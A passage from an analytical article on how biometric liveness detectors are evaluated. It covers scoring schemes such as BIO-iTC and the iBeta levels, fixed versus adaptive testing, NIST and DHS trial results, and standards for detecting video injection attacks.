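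Adding the points also hides which factors they came from. Twelve points could come from skill and equipment, or mostly from a guard and an attempt limit. A bank that plans to use the product without either would need to subtract the points for access, which it can do only if it has the score for each factor.

For phones and computers, BIO-iTC fixes some of the scores in advance. Access to a practice device is always rated easy, because anyone can buy one, and access during the real attack is always rated moderate, so every attack on a phone starts with 4 points. Evaluators can add at most one point for the time spent finding an attack, because they have to finish all their attack testing within a week. The test covers only Basic attacks, which score below 10. An attack that takes proficient skill both to find and to repeat gets another 6 points, which puts it out of scope. When evaluators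 try to improve a promising fake, they must keep its cost and preparation time close to those of the original so that it stays Basic.

So the phone test provides little evidence of how well a phone resists a patient or skilled attacker. It would be unremarkable for a thief to find a method on the tenth day, but no evaluator working under these rules would have had time to find it.

### The simpler schemes

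The FIDO Alliance uses a shorter version of BEAT. According to ISO/IEC 30107-3, FIDO assumes that the attacker knows the product and has access to it. It therefore considers only time, expertise, equipment and the source of the victim's trait, which it divides into three levels. This simplification suits phones, since an attacker can buy the same model and study it at home, but it would suit a guarded border gate less well.

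FIDO's pass criterion also concerns the whole system. The presentation attack section of the FIDO Alliance's 2019 requirements covers limits on attempts and the share of impostor attacks that end in a match.

The best-known levels on the market are iBeta's. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not define a Level 1, 2 or 3, so a vendor that claims to be "ISO Level 2" is describing an iBeta test. In Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*, iBeta's biometrics project manager, Gail Audette, says the company originally based its levels on levels A, B and C, which the researcher Stephanie Schuckers had proposed. The article describes the levels as confusing to customers.

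Level 1 covers fakes that are cheap and easy to make. iBeta's *IDfy PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2023) describes a week of testing on one phone with fakes made using only "simple, readily available methods". Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards*, a vendor's guide to the tests, gives the Level 1 budget as $30.

According to Unidata, Level 2 testing allows a budget of up to $300 for each type of attack and two to four days of preparation, including about 24 hours of hands-on work. The laboratory makes about 150 attempts with each type and 200 to 250 genuine presentations, for a total of around 1,100. To pass, a product must let through no more than 1% of attacks and reject no more than 15% of genuine presentations.

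If the 1% limit applies to each type separately, one success in 150 attempts is a pass and two are a fail. Even no successes in 150 independent attempts would not show that the true rate is below 1%, because by the rule of three, that result rules out only true rates above 2%.

iBeta launched Level 3 for faces in June 2025. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article based on interviews with iBeta staff, describes custom-made, hyper-realistic masks from several countries and pieces by artists that mimic the movements an active system asks for. Testers also adjust the lighting and surroundings to suit the product. The level represents an attacker with considerable funding and background knowledge, while Level 2 attacks are less carefully targeted. Unidata reports up to seven days of preparation for each type of attack, no fixed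 budget and a pass limit of 5%.

The higher level thus has the looser limit. This is defensible, because stopping 95% of excellent masks may be harder than stopping 99% of paper ones. But for buyers, a Level 3 pass does not mean that a detector lets through even fewer attacks than one that passed Level 2.

iBeta staff say that a vendor may also retry twice after failing the readiness review and once after failing during the test. Suppose a detector misses 2% of one type of attack, twice the Level 2 limit. With 150 independent attempts, it has about a 20% chance of passing on that type by luck, and about a 35% chance if it can take the whole test twice. If the company uses the first failure to improve its detector, the second test is fairer than this calculation suggests.

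iBeta's limits are easier to check than BIO-iTC's points. Two people can agree on whether a mask cost more than $300, but they may argue about whether its maker was "proficient". The price of this simplicity is that money and days don't cover everything. A tester who has made fake faces for ten years will get more out of $300 than a thief who is trying it for the first time.

### Would two laboratories give the same score?

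Tekampe and colleagues accept that a single attack can have several correct scores. A layman might spend a month making a fake finger that a proficient attacker could make in a day. On BIO-iTC's scale, the layman's search scores 4 points and the proficient attacker's scores 2. Evaluators are supposed to score all the sensible combinations and keep the lowest. But they can only score the ones they think of, and an evaluator who has never heard of the mask maker would give the mask 24 points, twice its lowest score.

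Each level is ten points wide, so small disagreements between raters can add up to a whole level. For example, one rater might think that repeating an attack takes a week, proficient skill and specialised equipment, while another thinks it takes a day, no skill and standard equipment. Their totals would differ by ten points.

The schemes also differ in how they rate access during the real attack. In the BEAT report, access is easy if the attacker needs one to three tries, medium for five to ten and difficult for more than 50. An attack that works once in 20 tries fits none of these ratings. Under BIO-iTC, the rating depends on whether the system limits attempts or raises an alarm. For an unreliable fake used against an unattended door with no attempt limit, access would be rated difficult under BEAT and easy under BIO-iTC.

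One judgement can decide whether an attack belongs in the required test, as a correction by BIO-iTC (2023) shows. Its toolbox, a library of standard attacks that evaluators must carry out, included fake fingerprints made with a curved mould. BIO-iTC had rated these at 8 points, within Basic, on the assumption that the attacker could get the print without the victim's full cooperation. But the instructions required the person to press a finger into the moulding material, which takes cooperation. Correcting this raised the score for access to the trait from 2 to 4 and the total to 10, so BIO-iTC removed the attacks from the required test in October 2023.

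The attack and the point table had not changed. The group had misclassified one factor, and correcting it by two points decided whether phone makers had to defend against a family of fakes. BIO-iTC also consulted other organisations that do similar tests. They too left cooperative attacks out of their equivalent of Basic, but gave them more than 4 points.

The usual way to make scoring more uniform is to give raters examples to copy. A Common Criteria supporting document by Spain's National Cryptologic Centre and the Autonomous University of Madrid rates sample attacks on fingerprint systems for this purpose, and the ISO/IEC annex of worked examples can be used the same way. BIO-iTC includes a suggested rating with each attack in its toolbox. Evaluators may change the rating to reflect the skill or knowledge the attack actually required, but they must report and justify the change.

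This should make laboratories' scores more consistent, but it can't ensure that the scores are correct. The toolbox itself suggested the score of 8 for curved fingerprints, so laboratories that followed it would have agreed on a wrong score. Measuring how well raters agree without suggested scores would require giving several laboratories the same attacks to score independently and comparing the totals.

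### When an attack becomes cheaper

A rating measures the effort an attack takes at the time it is rated. Under BIO-iTC's definitions, inventing an unpublished attack requires an expert, while following a published recipe requires only a layman. Publishing an attack can therefore quickly lower its score.

Suppose an expert needs more than a month and specialised equipment to find an attack, which scores 14 points. Repeating it takes a day, proficient skill, ordinary equipment and moderate access, which adds 8. The total of 22 means Moderate effort. If the expert then publishes the method, the next attacker needs only a day and proficient skill to get it working, so the score for finding it drops to 2 and the total to 10. A product that this attack defeats could correctly have been certified against Enhanced-Basic attackers before publication, but it no longer qualifies, even though its software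 is the same.

Scoring the phases separately limits how much publishing an attack lowers its score. Publication removes most of the points for finding the attack but leaves the points for repeating it, which count double. An attack that needs a skilled attacker and a cooperative victim every time still takes a lot of effort after its method is widely known.

Software attacks are less limited in this way, because a program can supply the skill as well as the instructions. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), which covers login software rather than biometrics, notes that unskilled attackers can use tools and scripts from the internet. It therefore combines the two phases into one rating and adds a "Replicability" factor. Products must resist attackers of at least Moderate potential.

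Generative AI moves some biometric attacks towards the software case. One example is a video in which a victim's photograph turns its head when a banking app requires it. If a computer vision expert has to spend a month writing the software, and a proficient operator then needs up to a week for each victim, the attack scores 8 points for finding it and 10 for repeating it, including 4 for access to the app, which amounts to Enhanced-Basic effort. If a consumer tool makes the same video in an afternoon, only the 4 points for access remain, the same as for a printed photo. The tool reduces the effort in both phases, so scoring them separately doesn't help.

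The scores of other attacks should change less, because a video generator does not cast silicone, distract a guard or obtain an image of the veins in someone's finger. The tool can also make an attack easy to carry out without making it hard to detect. The attacker still has to show the video on a screen, and a detector that recognises screens will catch an AI-generated video as readily as a stolen one. But more people can now attempt this attack, which changes its level. Injection attacks, which need no screen, have their own levels.

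The usual response is to rate attacks again at intervals. BIO-iTC regularly reviews the threats to biometric systems, and it keeps the curved fingerprints in its toolbox in case they become relevant again. Evaluators must use the latest version of the toolbox. They must also search for kinds of fake that have become public since its release and take no more than Basic effort.

An evaluator who finds a new attack has to report it to BIO-iTC and may not use it in an evaluation until the group has approved it and published a new version of the toolbox. The rule keeps evaluations comparable, since otherwise one product might be tested with an attack that its competitor never faced. But a laboratory can then know of a public attack that takes little effort and still be unable to fail a product with it. Evaluators may slightly modify attacks already in the toolbox, which reduces the problem for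 minor improvements but not for new ideas.

Maintaining such a list takes an organisation willing to do it for years. In a discussion draft on measuring the strength of authentication, NIST asked how to keep test procedures up to date as defences evolve, and whether there should be a central repository of knowledge. BIO-iTC's toolbox is one answer, though it covers only the devices and biometrics in the group's remit.

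A test level defined by a budget, unlike one defined by a list of attacks, can become harder without a change to its rules. If the price of good masks falls from $1,000 to $250, iBeta's Level 2 tests can include them under the existing $300 limit, provided the laboratory reassesses what that money can buy. Two products that passed Level 2 three years apart may therefore have faced quite different attacks, so a buyer needs the date of the test as well as the level.

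### What one level says about the next

Vendors still advertise Level 2 results. *Twyn earns iBeta Level 2 for facial liveness detection* (McConvey, 2026) reports one from October 2026, more than a year after Level 3 became available. Does passing Level 2 give any reason to expect success at Level 3?

A detector that stops cheap fakes may also stop expensive ones. A company that has worked hard enough to stop $300 fakes probably has competent engineers and varied training data, and a detector that has learned what living skin looks like might reject an expensive mask for the same reason as a cheap one. But a detector can also pass the lower levels by recognising features that only cheap fakes have, such as the edge of a tablet or the flatness of paper, and a tester couldn't tell from the score which kind of detector it was. Some iris detectors missed almost every contact lens when they had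 not been trained on contact lenses, which is a reason for caution.

The early results of Level 3 point the same way. In January 2026, about seven months after the launch, Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reported that Yoti, a digital identity company, was the first to pass. According to iBeta's Evan Call, several other companies were still trying. If they had already passed Level 2, as companies that attempt Level 3 often will have, that didn't guarantee they would pass Level 3. The evidence is weak because iBeta sells the test and benefits from its reputation for difficulty, and the article doesn't say how close the other companies came to passing.

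Passing a higher level is better evidence of resistance to weaker attacks under the Common Criteria than under iBeta's scheme. Common Criteria levels are cumulative, so a product that resists Moderate attackers must also withstand the Basic and Enhanced-Basic attacks that evaluators try. iBeta's levels are separate tests with separate pass limits. A detector could in principle pass Level 3 by stopping 95% of the best masks, yet fail Level 2 by missing 3% of attacks using some cheap fake.

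A pass at a fixed budget also doesn't show how much effort a successful attack would take. Two products could both pass Level 2 even if a $350 fake would fool one and nothing a laboratory could build for $5,000 would fool the other. The points system could distinguish them by scoring the easiest attack that works. In practice, Common Criteria evaluators stop at the product's target level, so they often don't find that attack either. If a laboratory kept testing until the detector failed and recorded the time, money and skill used, buyers would have a much better idea of how far the product is from the next level.

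## Fixed tests and tests in which the attacker adapts

Fixed and adaptive tests may start with the same attacks, but only in an adaptive test can a result change the next attack. Suppose a tester holds a silicone mask up to a banking app and the app rejects it. In a fixed test, the tester records the result and moves on to the next mask on the list. In an adaptive test, the tester can look for the reason, make the mask less shiny or move the lamp, and try again.

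A fixed test can still be hard, because its designers can buy expensive masks, collect thousands of images and hide them all from developers. But they choose all the attacks before seeing how the detector responds, so the test covers only attacks they thought of beforehand. The thief in the earlier banking example adapted to the detector's responses.

### The two-phase procedure

The text of ISO/IEC 30107-3 at Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh describes an adaptive procedure in its clause on making and using fakes. In the first phase, the evaluator tries a range of fakes. In the second, the evaluator takes each fake that the detector passed as genuine, presents it many more times and measures the error rate for that fake. If the rate exceeds a threshold, the fake counts as a successful attack.

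If a fake stays below the threshold, the evaluator should still make a special effort to find out whether making or presenting it differently would help. This step makes the procedure adaptive, since presenting the same fake 100 more times would only measure its error rate more precisely.

The strictest version sets the threshold at 0%. A fake must have succeeded once to reach the second phase, so a single further success is enough.

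The first phase can screen out fakes that would be useful to an attacker. If a laboratory presents each fake finger five times, one that fools the sensor half the time has a 97% chance of reaching the second phase, but one that works one time in ten has only a 41% chance. This is sensible for a phone that locks after five attempts, because a thief needs a reliable fake. At an unattended door with no limit on attempts, a burglar could succeed with the weaker finger, which the procedure would miss more often than not.

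The result also depends on the length of the second phase. With a 0% threshold, a fake that works one time in 100 has a 39% chance of counting as successful after 50 presentations and a 99% chance after 500. Two laboratories applying the same rule to the same product could therefore reach opposite results if they used different numbers of presentations.

Error rates from the second phase are also not comparable with ordinary ones, because the evaluator selected fakes that had already worked. In the earlier example of a species with one working mask in 20, that mask would reach the second phase and have an error rate of 100%, compared with 5% for the species. The clause adds to the confusion by having evaluators measure the rate for each selected fake but compare the rate for a species with the threshold.

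Little of this is compulsory. The standard has a list of clauses that an evaluation must follow in order to conform, and the clause containing the two-phase procedure is not on it:

| Part of the evaluation | Status in ISO/IEC 30107-3 |
|---|---|
| Stating the type of attacker and the types of attack | Required |
| Describing what output the detector gives | Required |
| Describing what the evaluator knew about how the detector works | Worded as a requirement, but outside the conformance list |
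| Describing changes to the fakes during the evaluation | Worded as a requirement, but outside the conformance list |
| Testing promising fakes again in a second phase | Optional |
| Trying to improve fakes that fall short | Recommended |
| Reporting the threshold and the number of second-phase tests | Optional |

A laboratory can therefore run an entirely fixed test and claim conformance. ISO/IEC give the example of LivDet, a fingerprint competition in which organisers run software on a stored collection of samples.

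### The golden fake

Common Criteria evaluations combine both kinds of test. The first stage, the functional test, resembles an ordinary accuracy test. The evaluator writes a test plan, estimates how much data the test needs and recruits subjects the developer doesn't know. The fakes can come from a standard toolbox. A product must pass this test before the next stage begins, because there is little point in looking for subtle weaknesses in a detector that misses obvious fakes.

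In the second stage, the vulnerability assessment, ISO/IEC expect evaluators to try at least the well-known attacks and to develop others of their own, up to the agreed attack potential. They may then find a golden fake that repeatedly beats a product with good error rates.

Suppose a functional test of a fingerprint sensor uses 50 silicone fingers, each presented ten times. The sensor rejects 49 of them every time but accepts the other one nine times out of ten. That makes nine misses in 500 presentations, an attack error rate of 1.8%, so the sensor passes if the limit is 5%.

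An evaluator doing a vulnerability assessment would want to know what was different about the last finger. Perhaps it was thinner than the others, so the warmth of the wearer's own finger reached the sensor. The evaluator casts ten more at that thickness, the sensor accepts most of them, and the product now fails. The rate of 1.8% was correct for someone who casts fingers without controlling their thickness, but an attacker who casts them thin could expect a rate closer to 90%. The thin fingers arguably form a new species, because they are made by a different method.

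The case is less clear if the evaluator can't work out why the finger succeeds or make another. The sensor still repeatedly accepts the finger, which carries only one person's print, but nobody knows how to impersonate a second person.

Proving that an attack works takes far fewer trials than proving that it doesn't. If a fake succeeds in ten independent presentations out of ten, its true success rate is at least 74% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row, by the rule of three. An adaptive tester can therefore put most of the effort into looking for new attacks and only a little into confirming each one.

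Measuring how often a detector wrongly flags genuine users takes many presentations in either kind of test. Under the "Rule of 30", a tester needs to observe at least 30 errors for a reasonably precise estimate, so measuring a bona fide error rate of 1% takes about 3,000 genuine presentations. ISO/IEC recommend more than the rule requires. The Common Criteria are a security framework and consider only the error rates that matter for security. A detector that rejected nearly everyone would be very hard to fool, so a buyer who cares about honest users may need a separate test of how often it rejects them.

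All seven Common Criteria assurance levels include a vulnerability assessment, but evaluators have more freedom in some assessments than in others. BIO-iTC's one-week limit and its approval rule for new attacks make the phone test considerably less adaptive than the general method.

### What the tester can learn from a failure

How well a tester can adapt depends on what the detector reveals. Suppose a detector scores each presentation from 0 to 100 and rejects anything above 50. The tester's first mask scores 95, a version with a matte finish scores 80, and one with real eyelashes scores 60. A tester who sees these scores knows that both changes helped and that a third might be enough, while one who sees only the decisions has three identical rejections and may well give up.

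Attackers can automate the search if they can get the scores. In hill climbing, a program makes a small change to the input, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. ISO/IEC list hill climbing among the attacks that biometric evaluators need to consider.

Some products don't report a decision. An iris camera may fail to capture a printed eye without indicating whether the liveness check caught the print or the image was too blurry to use. The tester then can't tell whether to make the eye more lifelike or use a better printer. ISO/IEC point out that a system's designer may prefer to give no response, because any response could reveal something to an attacker about how the detector works.

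Feedback after a failed attempt can help an attacker. If a fingerprint reader displays "finger too wet", the message is useful to an honest customer, but also to someone using a fake finger made of damp gelatine. Evaluators who test login systems have to state whether the product gives such feedback, and list the messages.

Knowing the detector's design can save even more time. A tester who knows which property a fingerprint sensor measures can look for a material that shares it. The standard gives the example of animal proteins, which have defeated some detectors, and notes that an attacker can also treat a fake just before use to make it seem natural for a while.

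There is a good argument for giving testers more information than an attacker would have. A tester has a few weeks at most, while a criminal group may have a year, and design documents can make up for some of the difference. But the tester then has to work out whether an outsider could have found the same attack. The points schemes account for this in their score for knowledge of the product.

### NIST's test of stored images

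The 2023 NIST study by Ngan and colleagues is probably the largest published fixed test of face liveness detection. Developers could each submit up to two algorithms, free of charge, as compiled software. NIST ran all 82 algorithms on its own computers against nine types of attack, with no live camera or special sensors.

According to Ngan and colleagues, the test runs every algorithm on the same stored images because this makes the comparison fair and repeatable, and allows a much larger test than would be possible live. But the test leaves out everything that happens while a camera captures a face.

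All the attack methods were public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them. But NIST did not tell developers which methods it had chosen, to discourage them from tuning their algorithms to specific attacks. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers could detect well.

The table gives the share of impersonation attacks that algorithms missed when NIST set their thresholds to flag 1% of genuine images. The algorithms were prototypes from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

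| Attack | Images | Best algorithm | Tenth-best algorithm | Four algorithms combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 59% | 10% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 0.6% |
| Printed photo or tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Printed photo or tablet, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |

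Tenth out of 82 is still a good rank. The median algorithm missed 90% of Type 1 attacks, and more than ten algorithms missed all of them. Evasion was even harder to detect. The best of the 27 algorithms tested on it missed 62% of Type 4 attacks.

An algorithm's rank in a fixed test depends on the scoring rules, even though they are the same for every algorithm. iProov's first algorithm was among those that missed every Type 1 attack when false flags were limited to 1%. But when NIST instead set thresholds so that 1% of Type 1 attacks got through, it flagged 6.9% of genuine images, fewer than any other algorithm. A scoring rule probably explains the difference. NIST counts an image that an algorithm fails to process as flagged, and this algorithm failed to process 1.6% of genuine images, so no useful threshold could bring its false flags down to 1%.

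The last column of the table comes from an experiment that NIST could run only because it had stored the images. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores that four algorithms gave each image. The combination did better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, or equalled it where that algorithm missed none. This makes sense if different algorithms fail on different images, so that a high score from one makes up for a low score from another.

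The improvement on Type 1, from 7% to 0.4%, may somewhat overstate the benefit of combining algorithms, because the researchers chose the four for having done well in the same test and nobody had tried to fool the combination. For evasion, a different set of four reduced the error rate on Type 4 from 62% to 26%. But that combination missed 15% of the zoomed-in photographs, compared with 6% for the best single algorithm.

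The zoomed-in photographs also give a small example of what adaptation can do. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics tied for first place on the wider shots, missing none. On the zoomed-in versions it dropped out of the top ten, meaning it missed roughly 6% or more. A person whose printed photograph had just failed would probably try hiding its edges next. NIST's researchers anticipated this step and included it in the test, but a fixed test can't include the third or fourth step that an attacker might discover.

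NIST doesn't appear to have published another round of liveness results since 2023. Liveness was still among its face benchmarks in April 2025, when Hanaoka (2025) described them in *FATE* as repeatable, fair and statistically robust. NIST has kept up a related test of morphs, images that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same document. The accuracy summary in its *FATE MORPH* dates from January 2026. NIST's interest in live attacks also seems to be growing. In April 2026 it was looking for a senior researcher to work on measuring the detection of real-time deepfakes and on preventing injection attacks, according to Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026).

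### Competitions and recurring tests

Academic competitions are mostly fixed tests too. LivDet has compared fingerprint liveness software since 2009 and held another edition in 2025. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a newer, much larger competition for faces, with a dataset of 2,875 participants, 18,250 genuine videos and 679,097 forged ones. For each participant, the organisers simulated 54 types of attack, 14 physical and 40 digital. Of the 137 teams that entered, 12 reached the final round.

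A dataset of 679,097 videos makes it less likely that a detector will do well by recognising one or two kinds of fake. But the organisers made about four videos per person for each type of attack, and made none of them in response to what the finalists' detectors did, so the videos should not be counted as separate attempts to beat a detector. A single tester with one good detector might, in a few hours, find an attack that none of the videos contains.

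When a fixed test is repeated, developers can learn from each round while the attacks stay the same. A bank worries about the reverse, in which attackers adapt to a detector that stays the same. NIST sent developers a report card for each algorithm, although the limit of two submissions gave them few chances to use it. Organisers can prevent this learning by replacing the attacks in every round, but then they can't tell whether a change in the error rate comes from better detectors or different attacks.

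### The Homeland Security trials

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has faced this problem in its own tests. Its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) ended in 2024, and the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) followed in 2025. According to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*, one aim of the rally was to measure performance against "realistic and sophisticated attacks".

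The liveness part of RIVTD covered 21 systems, six active and 15 passive. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* gives the main limits as below 3% each for missed attacks and false flags. Failure to respond counted as an error for a genuine user but not for an attack. DHS also wanted active systems to complete transactions in less than 30 seconds and satisfy more than 90% of users.

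Two of the passive systems stopped every attack. The one from the company ID R&D missed the usability threshold on one of the three smartphones in the test, and the other missed it on all three, as reported in Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

The 2025 rally tested six active and 12 passive systems. According to a press release from one of the vendors, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), passive systems processed samples that DHS had collected earlier, whereas the test of active systems covered the whole capture process with real users. The passive test was therefore fixed in the strict sense. In the active test, people had to repeat the attacks for each system, so no two systems faced exactly the same ones. This was still a fixed test if the testers kept to the same methods regardless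 of the results.

Apart from the one passive system that met the limit for missed attacks, only two came close, according to Biometric Update. Of the six active systems, three met that limit and two met the limit for false flags. DHS did not name the vendors, but several identified themselves:

| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | About 6% | Missed the 5% limit for false flags |
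| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | Met every limit |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | Met every limit |

Identy.io's system was the only one of the 18 to stop every attack, but it missed one of the limits. That was the right result under DHS's rules, which protect honest users as well as stopping fraud. A bank with valuable accounts and a good help desk might still prefer it to Idemia's, which met every limit but let through about one attack in 30. Because DHS used a fixed set of attacks, neither result measures how long either system would hold out against someone who kept improving the fakes.

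The two trials are hard to compare, even though DHS ran both. Paravision missed 3.3% of attacks in RIVTD, which exceeded the 3% limit. Idemia also missed 3.3% in the 2025 rally but met the limit, so DHS must have relaxed it, at least for active systems. The limit for false flags rose from 3% to 5%.

Paravision's error rate fell from 3.3% to 1.7% between the trials. Its software may have improved, since the company released a new version between them. But its chief product officer, Joey Pritikin, also says in Biometric Update's *Paravision builds on RIVTD success with Liveness 2.0 release* that the threshold the company recommended for RIVTD may have favoured usability too much. A stricter threshold would reduce missed attacks without any improvement in the detector, although it would normally increase false flags. A change in the attacks could also have had an effect. DHS could have separated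 these explanations by running the old software on the new attacks.

The next rounds will change more of the test at once. In September 2026, DHS opened applications for an expanded rally that includes attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the second round, RIVR-2, has benchmarks for identity document checks, selfie matching, liveness and deepfake detection. For RIVR-3, the department plans tougher datasets, recurring tests and results that name the vendors.

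Tougher datasets should help separate the best systems. They will also make it harder to measure progress from year to year, unless DHS keeps some of the old attacks in each new set. Recurring tests would give developers more chances to learn which attacks the department tends to use.

### Weighing the two kinds of test

A buyer who wants to choose among 20 products needs a fixed test, or something close to it. An adaptive tester produces different attacks for each product, so the results depend on the tester as well as the detector, and the same product could easily pass at one laboratory and fail at another. If each idea a tester tries has a 4% chance of leading to a repeatable attack on a given product, a laboratory that tries 20 ideas has a 56% chance of beating the product, and one that tries 60 has a 91% chance. With a more skilled tester, whose ideas work 12% of the time, the first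 laboratory would have a 92% chance after 20 ideas.

This uncertainty affects passes much more than failures. If a tester beats a detector ten times in a row with a fake that others can copy, the detector has a real weakness, however clever or lucky the tester was. If the tester finds nothing, the detector may be strong, or the tester may have lacked time or imagination. A vendor that can choose its laboratory also has a reason to avoid the most inventive one.

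Fixed tests give reliable error rates for the attacks in the set, and another laboratory with the same images and software should get the same figures. But a determined attacker will also try attacks outside the set. A low error rate in a fixed test is therefore best read as a sign that the detector is worth testing against an attacker who adapts, which is how the Common Criteria use it.

A laboratory gets only some of the advantages of both methods if it saves every attack that its adaptive testers discover and uses the collection as a fixed test for later products. BIO-iTC's toolbox works roughly like this, and it spares each evaluator from starting from nothing. But an attack refined against one detector exploits that detector's particular weaknesses. A second product may stop it easily and have a different weakness that nobody has looked for. The second product would then get a better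 result partly because the testers hadn't practised on it.

Adaptive tests compare products more fairly when the effort is the same for each product and the attacks are allowed to differ. A laboratory could give the same team ten days with each product, the same budget for materials and the same information about the design. The order would still matter, because the team would know more by the time it reached the last product. Using several teams and varying the order would reduce this problem, but it would cost much more than running software on stored images.

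A second team can also give some idea of what the first one missed. If one team finds six repeatable attacks on a product and another, working separately, finds five, three of which are the same, they have found eight between them. Biologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their simplest formula gives 6 × 5 / 3, or ten attacks in total, which leaves two that neither team found. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every attack is equally easy to find, and two teams with similar training will tend to find the same easy attacks and miss the same difficult ones.

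## Injection attacks and the limits of what a test covers

Two teams testing a product can both miss an attack that their instructions exclude, however inventive they are. ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes injection attacks, so a liveness check can pass the standard's tests and still accept a fake video that a thief feeds into the system in place of the camera's output.

### Where the false data enters

In the bank's login check, the camera in the customer's phone records a video of her face. Software then extracts her facial features from the video and compares them with her stored record, and the bank accepts or rejects her. A thief with a mask presents it to the camera, while a thief who injects a video inserts it after the camera, and the software treats it as if the camera had just recorded it.

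ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard on injection, calls these type 1 and type 2 attacks. The framework part of the 30107 series describes nine points of attack, including these two.

| Where the attack happens | What the attacker does | Standard for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera (type 1) | Shows a photograph, a screen or a mask | ISO/IEC 30107-3 |
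| Between the camera and feature extraction (type 2) | Replaces the camera's video with another one | CEN/TS 18099, and the draft ISO/IEC 25456 |
| Elsewhere, such as the stored records | Tampers with data or software | Neither; this is a matter for general security testing |

Remote identity checks are the most exposed to injection attacks because the camera belongs to the customer, or to a thief posing as the customer, and the bank cannot inspect it.

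Injection also removes many of the clues that a liveness check relies on. In the earlier example, the bank's check detected the thief's tablet from its edge and the fingers around it. If the thief injects the same video, the check receives only the customer's blinking face. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* says that liveness detection still gives some protection, since a forged video has to get past it, but that it cannot deal with every such attack.

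### Have attackers moved to this route?

The official evidence mostly concerns what agencies were worried about and when. In January 2022, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Remote Identity Proofing*, a study of attacks on remote identity checks. According to its summary, the study focuses on presentation attacks, such as photographs, replayed videos, 3D masks and deepfakes. In an undated account of a workshop, ENISA described most attacks as low-tech, such as showing someone else's face on a display.

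ENISA's *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (March 2024) has separate sections on injection attacks and on controls against them. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, people the agency surveyed named injection and deepfakes shown to the camera as biometric attacks that are especially hard to counter.

Researchers have also published evidence that the attack works. The ISO/IEC draft cites papers from 2022 and 2023 in which Carta and colleagues carried out injection attacks on face liveness detectors and on a remote identity check that used a passport. These experiments can't show how often criminals use such attacks.

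Claims about the number of real attacks come largely from the industry. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* attributes the claim that attacks are rising to companies that sell identity verification. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* repeats a forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, which comes from a buyer's guide that Biometric Update produced with a research firm. Vendors have an interest in these numbers. They can also count only the attacks they notice, so a company that improves its injection detector will report more attacks even if criminals are no more active.

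There are good reasons to expect attackers to switch from presentation attacks to injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports Carta's argument that good liveness detectors easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a motive to bypass the camera. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) add that each presentation attack takes manual work, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat the attack in bulk.

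It is harder to establish that better liveness detection caused the move to injection attacks. Deepfake software also improved during these years, which alone would have made injection more attractive. Attackers also still use presentation attacks, which Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes as a popular everyday method. The evidence fits attackers adding injection to their methods better than it fits a complete switch.

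### Separating the method from the content

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing injection detection, in November 2024. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, CEN approved the specification provisionally for three years and will ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard.

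The 2025 edition that some vendors and laboratories cite seems to be the 2024 text under a national label. DIN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) is the German version of the 2024 document. The Swedish version, from SIS (2026), is marked as a first edition and has the same scope.

The specification distinguishes the injection method, the way the attacker gets false data into the system, from the injection attack instrument, the false data itself. The ISO/IEC draft keeps this distinction and defines an attack type as one method combined with one species of content, such as deepfake videos made with the same software.

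Each half of the attack needs its own defence. Suppose the thief gets a genuine recording of the customer from an earlier login and injects it. A deepfake detector will find no signs of manipulation because nobody has manipulated the video. The bank can still stop the attack by detecting that the video did not come from a real camera, or by asking for a movement that the recording doesn't contain.

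Defences against the injection method include checking for a simulated camera or a modified phone, and using cryptography to prove which device sent the video. Defences against the injected video itself include looking for flaws, such as blur around the mouth, and asking the user to follow unpredictable instructions. The draft suggests that having more than 100 possible sequences of instructions can defeat videos prepared in advance. If the bank picks one of 100 sequences at random and the thief has prepared a video for only one, each try has a 1% chance of success and five tries have about a 5% chance. The thief can instead alter a video live, but live fakes usually have more visible flaws.

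CEN's specification has four exclusions:

- presentation attacks, which it leaves to the ISO/IEC 30107 series
- attacks at any other point in the system
- the implementation of cryptographic mechanisms
- injected content that the system rejects for poor quality

The third exclusion, testing how well developers have used cryptography, is the most awkward. ISO/IEC note that defences against injection methods usually depend on cryptography, and in their draft they tell developers to use it to protect the whole channel from the camera to the biometric system. But an evaluation can conform without following the clause that contains this instruction. A product could therefore pass even if its main defence has a flaw that the evaluators weren't required to look for.

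### The draft international test

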